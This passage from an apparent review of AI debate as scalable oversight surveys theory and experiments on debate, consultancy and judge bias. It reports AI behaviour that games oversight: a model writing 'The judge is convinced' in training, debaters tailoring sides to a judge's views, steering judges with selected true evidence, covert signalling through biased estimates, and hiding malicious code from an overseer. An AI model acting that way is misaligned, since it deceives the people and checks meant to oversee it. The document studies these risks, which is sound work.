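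The model's results are less encouraging when the judge makes mistakes. In ordinary online learning, if 1% of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%. In learning by debate, each wrong verdict can cause several further mistakes. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so wrong verdicts may do less harm in real training.

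### Many independent lines of evidence

Scientists also prefer conclusions that don't depend on a single result. Li and colleagues give a similar reason for their rule, arguing that if each piece of evidence relies on fuzzy human judgement, people should distrust an argument that one wrong piece would overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of ρ in empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. A mathematical proof is different because every step has to hold. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in a form a computer can verify, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

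Scientists usually want lines of evidence to be independent as well as numerous. Sixty-six papers that rely on the same faulty instrument are little better than one. Random checks would expose the fault if the judge could recognise it in any of the papers, but a judge who overlooks it once may overlook it every time. The majority rule for combining the papers can also be wrong, because most published papers may support a claim that unpublished studies would contradict. Checking individual papers would not reveal this. The debaters and the judge would have to question the rule itself, but the protocol assumes that everyone agrees on it at the start.

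Requiring stable arguments would also exclude some good ones. The claim that the school programme's average covers all twenty schools has a ρ of 20, so under a limit of 4, a critic could object and win even if the average did include every school. For a claim this small, it is easier to let the critic name a missing school, as in the original game.

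## When a debate makes the judge more accurate

The proofs behind these protocols assume that critics calculate correctly and judges follow the rules. Only experiments can show whether real models and people argue and judge well enough for a debate to help. Researchers have run such experiments with language tasks since 2022, and the results depend heavily on what they compare the debate with.

### How the tests work

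Researchers choose questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, and pick a judge who is weaker than the debaters at the task or has less information. The judge reads a debate and chooses an answer, and the researchers count how often it is right. The judge might have done just as well without the debate, so the researchers also measure accuracy under direct judging, where the judge answers alone, and consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer.

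Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model has learned only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

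But chatbots don't normally defend wrong answers half of the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would give on its own. Suppose the adviser is right on 84% of the questions and the judge always accepts its answer. The judge will score 84% in open consultancy and 50% in the original version. A debate that brings the judge to 75% is therefore 25 points better than the original version but 9 points worse than open consultancy.

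The information gap matters just as much. In many experiments the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, so a debater who quotes the relevant passage will help the judge. In the schools example, such a judge would be assessing the programme without the data file. A judge who has the file but hasn't thought to count the schools needs a different kind of help. That case is closer to overseeing an AI system whose work is fully visible but too difficult to check.

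### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer, with up to three short quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could consult the whole story. Quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

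The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team ran another experiment with rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals as well. The differences could easily be due to chance.

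Michael and colleagues then hid all of the story from the judge except the passages that the debaters quoted. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, and a typical debate revealed only about 3.5% of the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with AI debaters and both AI and human judges. The table shows how often the judges were right.

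| Debaters and judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as debater, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate helped except in the 2023 experiment when the debater was GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 quoted little evidence and defended false answers badly. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers were much better liars and fooled the judges in 40% of the cases where they defended the wrong answer. About half of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies happened because they couldn't get the key evidence out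 of a dishonest adviser, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to quote.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasive speakers mislead the judge. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Persuasiveness seems less dangerous when both sides have it and the true answer is easier to defend. Scientists who refuse public debates often worry that the better speaker will be on the wrong side.

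Some of the benefit of debate comes from hearing both answers defended. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a comparison called double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On the harder questions, judges scored 56.7% with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate, so adding the second adviser accounted for more than half of the improvement. On the easier questions, the scores were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so it accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

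Even a good debate helped judges less than reading the story did. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge with the full text was right 92.5% of the time. These experiments show that debaters can pass evidence to a judge who lacks it, but they reveal little about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't work out what it means.

### When the judge can see everything

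*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Where the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat direct judging for all but the weakest judge.

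When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had mixed results compared with direct judging. One middling judge, GPT-3.5, did better with a debate, and another showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than alone, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged copies of itself, but that result is weak evidence about oversight, since the judge was as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

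In the open versions of the experiments, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, it convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Catching wrong answers is probably worth more in training, because a judge who rewards whatever answer the model chooses will reinforce its mistakes.

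### A critic who may agree

In most of these experiments, somebody still had to defend a false answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic from the same model reads the solution and says whether it is right. They then argue for their positions, which may be the same, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer explains and defends its solution without a critic.

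The problems had to have reliable answers, which proved a serious difficulty. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a popular collection of programming tasks, debate seemed to make judges much less accurate. They accepted 90% of the solutions marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty marking. One task asked for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. This suggests ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the automatic test required nine. Their review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks, and about three quarters of the flaws were serious enough to affect whether a solution counted as correct.

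The experiment used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. It scored judges by a measure called macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because the proposer was usually right. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 74% accurate without checking any.

Precision is the share of solutions the judge labels "correct" that really are correct. Recall is the share of all correct solutions that the judge labels "correct". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the label "correct" and the F1 for the label "incorrect", which is calculated the same way. The judge who accepts everything gets about 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is about 0.43.

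The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was, in hundredths, with debate than with consultancy. The last column shows the gain from adding only one critique to the solution.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 18.5 |
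| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 2.3 |

The first three gains are too large to be due to chance, but the puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The gain for the Claude models could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The last two pairings show no detectable gain, although the experiment could have missed one smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

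In two of the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models, adding a critique to the solution cut the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and hardly changed its acceptance of right ones. Claude Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself, and the critique made it 33 points more likely to accept them.

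### What separates the successes from the failures

According to Elasky and colleagues, a debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the schools example, the critic has to be more likely than the judge to notice that two schools are missing, and the judge has to open the file instead of just noting that the critic disagrees.

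The first condition requires more than a critic that is good at checking solutions. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, which is often given as the reason debate should work. The critics in the two failed pairings were good at checking too, but their judges were already about as good, so the judges had nothing to gain. On the programming problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.79 with no help, while Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66.

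For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, it had done so in at least 78% of these transcripts, with or without a critic. In the failed pairings, adding a critic reduced that share from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise what the two sides had said and then choose.

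Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so we can't tell whether one of them would be enough. The successful judges may also have done little evaluation of their own. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, the larger Qwen judge has a recall of about 88% when the critic is right and only 47% when the critic is wrong. The critic probably makes its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the difference, but the researchers suspect that the judge often just accepts the critic's answer.

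In every successful pairing, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Developers could have got nearly the same result by using the critic's opinion alone. That is fine when the critic is trying to be accurate, as these critics were, but the reason for having a judge is that a critic might not be trying to be accurate.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. When the team replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge of the same size as the debaters, the gain on the programming problems fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better in consultancy while the debate score hardly moved. The original judge's instructions had told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. Simplifying them reduced the gain to 7.3 points, again because the consultancy score rose. With both changes, the gain was 1.9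 points, which could be chance. A critic is therefore most useful where no better judge is available, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When the Qwen judges were given two proposers, each defending its own solution, the larger judge's score didn't clearly change and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points. A second adviser helped a lot in the earlier reading experiment, but those two advisers defended opposite answers, so one of them was always arguing for the correct answer.

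### Objections to the measure, and the mathematics results

Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2023 experiment with student debaters, raised two objections in reply to the post. The first was that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if the judge is guessing. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so debate might score higher without helping them find the truth. Elasky and colleagues calculated that for the larger Qwen models, guessing at the observed rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen models on programming and by about 11 for both puzzle pairings.

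His second objection was that a critic who is free to agree is more like a marking aid than an opponent, and that oversight needs tests in which somebody is trying to mislead the judge. The researchers accepted that their debates aren't adversarial. Their experiments therefore test whether a second opinion from a capable model helps a weaker one, but they don't test the main argument for debate, which depends on each side trying to win.

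The updated post also adds mathematics problems. The team had avoided them at first because a correct final answer can hide a bad argument. In one trial debate, the critic approved a solution with the right answer without checking the step the whole solution depended on. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 on these problems.

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
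|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, which makes five out of eight overall. But in all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after reading the solution alone. For the gpt-oss models, debate improved on consultancy by 6.4 points, but this only returned the judge to the accuracy it would have had without any arguments. Only the larger Qwen models gained from debate by that stricter comparison. Some of debate's apparent benefit therefore comes from undoing the harm that one-sided advocacy can do to the judge's accuracy.

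### One critique and the referee's report

On code and puzzles, the judge's entire gain came from the critic's first statement, and later speeches neither helped nor hurt. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues had also found that extra rounds made no difference, as had Kenton and colleagues, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* one round worked as well as two. A partial exception is Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, in which an extra rebuttal helped more when they weakened the judge.

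This doesn't refute the idea of narrowing a dispute round by round, as in the game with prime numbers. The debaters here weren't required to narrow the dispute, so their later speeches mostly repeated or defended what the judge could already check. The problems were also small enough for a critic to point directly to the fault, for example by giving an input that makes the program fail.

A solution with one independent critique is a little like a paper with a referee's report. The critic reads the complete work, can approve it, and doesn't have to argue for an alternative, and somebody else makes the decision. The benefit came from the critique and the back-and-forth added nothing, which is encouraging for scientists who are sceptical of debate.

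The likeness to peer review is limited. A referee's objections usually lead authors to change the paper, and those changes account for much of the value of their reply. The proposer in these experiments couldn't revise its solution, so a reply could only affect the verdict. Editors also usually know more about the subject than these judges did. And the critic was always a copy of the proposer, from the same family of models as the judge, while a journal can look for referees who think differently from the authors. AI reviewers of scientific papers repeat one another's points far more than human referees do, so a critic from the same family may well miss the same faults as the judge. Elasky and colleagues planned to test critics from other families.

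### Larger gaps in ability

A future judge may be much further behind the debaters than Qwen3.5-35B is behind Qwen3.5-122B. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate what happens as the gap grows. It measures general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings come from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A player rated D points below an opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) chance of winning, which is 1 in 11 when the gap is 400 points.

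In one study, researchers had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and fitted lines to the results. In most versions of the debate game, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. This is a good sign, since the debaters' gains in skill seemed to cancel each other out. But in a game about hiding malicious behaviour in a program, added ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

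They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. The estimate for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, and it gets closer to 50% as the gap widens. A random player almost never wins the other games, so their success rates can't be compared directly with debate's.

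These figures come from simple games that the models weren't trained to play, but they fit the other experiments fairly well. Debate seems to help most when the judge is weak enough to need it but strong enough to check a specific objection. The strength required may differ between people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges even without hidden information, so experiments with AI judges may underestimate what people could do.

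### Resolving the disagreement together

If weak judges struggle to decide between two opponents, the opponents could try to resolve the disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from human mediation. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree, for up to five turns. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

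The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges, two small models, could see everything the advisers saw.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judges. Debate did badly even by modest standards. A judge who tossed a coin to choose between the two advisers would have scored 50%, since one of them was always right. Debate also did worse than having the advisers explain their answers separately.

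The judge contributed very little to the success of joint resolution. The advisers nearly always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method also did slightly worse than the better adviser in each pair, which had been right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion. A judge who knew which adviser to trust could have relied on that adviser's initial answer, though in practice the judge may not know. Joint resolution lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who did about 3 percentage points better with a debate.

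People who argue about a crux don't often change their minds. The experts and forecasters who discussed AI risk for eight weeks hardly changed their views. GPT-4o, one of the advisers, had the opposite weakness. It switched answers in 86% of its moves, and 36% of its moves replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both advisers settle on the wrong answer, because a judge who accepts almost every agreement will almost always accept that answer too.

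They assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. Irving and colleagues tried to avoid this assumption by giving debaters opposed rewards. An adviser trying to make a false answer win might not need the other to collude. If the other were a model that gives way as quickly as GPT-4o, the adviser could probably succeed just by refusing to change its answer.

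## Prior beliefs, rhetoric and bias in judges

The argument for AI debate depends on the judge correctly deciding the small question left at the end. A model that accepts whatever two advisers agree on can't be relied on to do this. People may fail in other ways, by holding on to what they already believe or siding with the speaker who sounds more expert.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed studying human judges through debates in which people play every part. At the time, AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell had already tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, the judge, a layperson who had been present throughout, misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was honest. The honest expert couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected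 the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions.

They also warned that honest debaters might win in an experiment only because nobody had practised lying. The warning applies to all the experiments on judges described here, since none trained the debaters to win.

Judges' mistakes do the most harm when they go in the same direction. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but if judges regularly prefer longer speeches, training will teach models to give longer speeches. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such consistent mistakes "systematic human error" and lists causes such as existing opinions, limited attention and moral blind spots. Models do find such weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, for example, saw a model start writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced" during training.

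In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. They name five weak points: biased judgement that varies with context, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Debate mainly addresses the lack of expertise, and it could either reduce or increase the bias.

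### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as a subject because people have strong opinions about it. They selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, from 650 candidates. The judges had to say whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

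In each of 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false". They cited sources, and the judge could question them. In the 448 consultancies, a single copy defended one answer, which was right about half the time. The judges answered before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

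Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the 4.7 could be due to chance. Debates made both groups about 7 points more accurate. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62% in the debate sessions. Their general opinions about the pandemic apparently had little to do with which claims they got wrong. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions, but it is a weak test of whether debate can overcome an opinion that leads to the wrong answer.

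A single adviser strongly influenced the judges. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of them ended with the right answer. Advisers who argued for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had begun with the wrong one, so the judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Even the debate score was worse than the 0.21 they would have scored by saying "70%" every time, which was their average accuracy after a debate.

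### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a test with 507 people in which general beliefs mattered much more. Maria Victoria Carro and her co-authors chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people follow closely, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image biological molecules and supersonic aircraft.

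Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at the speed of sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and later decided such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the false statement. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

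Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers because of the study's design. The topics were unfamiliar, and the team wrote false statements that were as detailed and plausible as the true ones. It also balanced the sample so that about half the participants held the wrong general belief. Before the debate, people in the debate group who held the wrong general belief chose the right specific statement only 20% of the time.

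The table compares the accuracy of human judges in the two experiments, before and after each kind of session.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Technology, right general belief | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| Technology, wrong general belief | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

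In the technology debates, people with the right general belief moved away from 50%. If the debates had merely confused people into guessing, everyone would have moved towards it. In the whole debate group, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one.

The debate group's final result of 57.6% is less impressive than its gain, because with only 92 people it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The consultancy group ended at 48.8%, and a difference of 9 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The consultancy group had also started 10 points higher, so it had less room to improve. The strongest evidence for debate is that many more people in the debate group corrected a mistake than made a new one.

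Carro's team also checked whether people had changed their minds about a whole subject or just about one statement. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the main group, but this result could also be due to chance.

Both experiments suggest that people judge better after hearing two sides than one, and that a single adviser can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the technology experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

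### AI judges

The results for AI judges conflict. Khan and colleagues found that people judged better than models in every format they tried. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people after a debate (69.8% against 70.1%). It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues told it to play a particular person, with an age, a political leaning and opinions about the disease. They also told the debaters about this person, which could have helped a dishonest debater tailor its arguments. But when the debaters didn't have this information, the judges were almost as accurate, at 77.3%.

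In the technology experiment, the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

The team then instructed models to hold a general belief that was either right or wrong. When given the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right specific statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the team told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stayed wrong may have been following the first of these instructions.

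Carro's team thinks its results conflict with those of Khan and colleagues because the judges started with different knowledge. In the earlier experiments, AI judges couldn't see the story, so they learned something new from the debaters' quotations. In Carro's experiments, the judges mostly had the facts from their training, and the debaters had to get them to give up a belief. Whatever the reason for the conflict, developers can't assume that a method that works with human judges will also work with the AI judges that replace them in most of the training.

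### Four rhetorical techniques

Scientists who avoid live debates often say that a good speaker can beat good evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this claim in written debates, with 369 people and four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that person guilty. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any, and the judges hadn't read the story.

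The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story and then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias:

- **Anchoring:** the side brought back its earlier information in a way designed to make first impressions count for more.
- **Jargon:** it used legal or technical language that added nothing to the argument.
- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
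- **Verbosity:** it spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason.

The 16 rewritten debates per story and the four originals made 68 debates. Each person judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit.

Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. A debate that would otherwise have split the judges evenly would split them about 59 to 41. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, since the researchers had planned for only 80 judges per technique.

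The researchers also selected which debates to use. Six AI models first judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unselected rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever wins, and does so many more times, so selected rhetoric may be the better guide to what a trained debater would do.

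A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same. This made the comparison cleaner, but it meant that the opponent never responded to the jargon or pointed out the fallacies. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to these techniques when nobody objects, but not how much an opponent's objections would protect them. The verbosity result has a further problem, because a judge who credits an additional reason isn't necessarily biased.

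Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every version of a story. With only two stories in each group, one group's stories may have been easier. Overall, the judges were right about half the time. Nobody judged these cases without a debate or with a single adviser, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

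The judges also had to decide the large question of who committed the crime. In the original proposal, the judge only has to check one narrow fact, such as whether the file for School 14 is empty. Jargon would make little difference to that check, though it might still affect a judge who ignores the rules and decides by overall impression.

### Arguing for what one believes

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie can also fail if the debater on the wrong side isn't lying. Most experiments assign one debater a false answer without checking whether the model believes it is false. A model that believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.

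In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' views before the debates. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, asking each one five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

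All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told where they came from, it preferred the ones that models had written against their own views. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this carries over from people to AI. A simpler possibility is that the judge usually shared the debaters' views, which would make a model arguing for its own view win more often even with worse arguments. The judge probably did have views of its own, since it chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that sincerity makes a debater more persuasive. The questions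 also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the correct side won.

In some of the debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without such a description. In a protocol where the proposer picks its own answer, this tendency would favour answers that the judge already likes. An honest opponent would then first have to change the judge's mind. Hiding the judge's identity might help, but a model can still learn what judges in general tend to believe.

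Speaking order also affected the judge's decisions in this experiment, but in the opposite direction from the detective stories. When one debater could read the other's speech before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. Having both sides write at the same time avoids this advantage.

### True statements that steer the judge

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false or changing the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue, gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right, but also wants people to think that poor maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence that hints at this. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody debated.

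The same could happen with the missing schools. If School 7 and School 14 are both missing from the average, the critic can win by naming either one. If it always names the school whose head teacher it wants to discredit, the proposer has no reason to object, because correcting the impression of the head teacher wouldn't change who wins. Zero-sum rewards set the debaters against each other only on the question the judge decides.

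Holland, Zhu and Xue calculate how much a debater could convey in this way under the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the proposer estimates how people's judgements would vary. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to allow small errors. A proposer could signal one thing by making every estimate slightly too high, or another by making every estimate slightly too low.

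The protocol's tolerance depends on K, which measures how much small changes in the judgements can change the result. When K is 1, the proposer can shift each estimate by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with hardly any effect on its chance of winning. The information it conveys this way grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so it would take several million steps with shifts of that size to reveal most of the answer to a yes-or-no question.

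No human reader would notice shifts this small, and the paper treats information as revealed even if the judge doesn't notice it. So the theorem is better evidence about hidden messages between machines than about persuading people. The bridge example is closer to the problem human judges face, but the paper doesn't test it on people.

Letting the critic also object when the proposer's estimates lean in one direction over many rounds would partly fix this. Examining 100 rounds together would reveal a lean one-tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. However, the judge would have to do more checking, and the rule would catch only a persistent lean in one direction. It would not help with the choice between School 7 and School 14.

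### Juries

Courts often use several jurors because one person may be careless or prejudiced. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that if judges make their mistakes independently, majority voting strengthens whatever tendency they already have to be right or wrong. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three judges and 71% with seven. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 29%.

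Carro's team tried this with its human judges. It sorted 216 people who had judged alone into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

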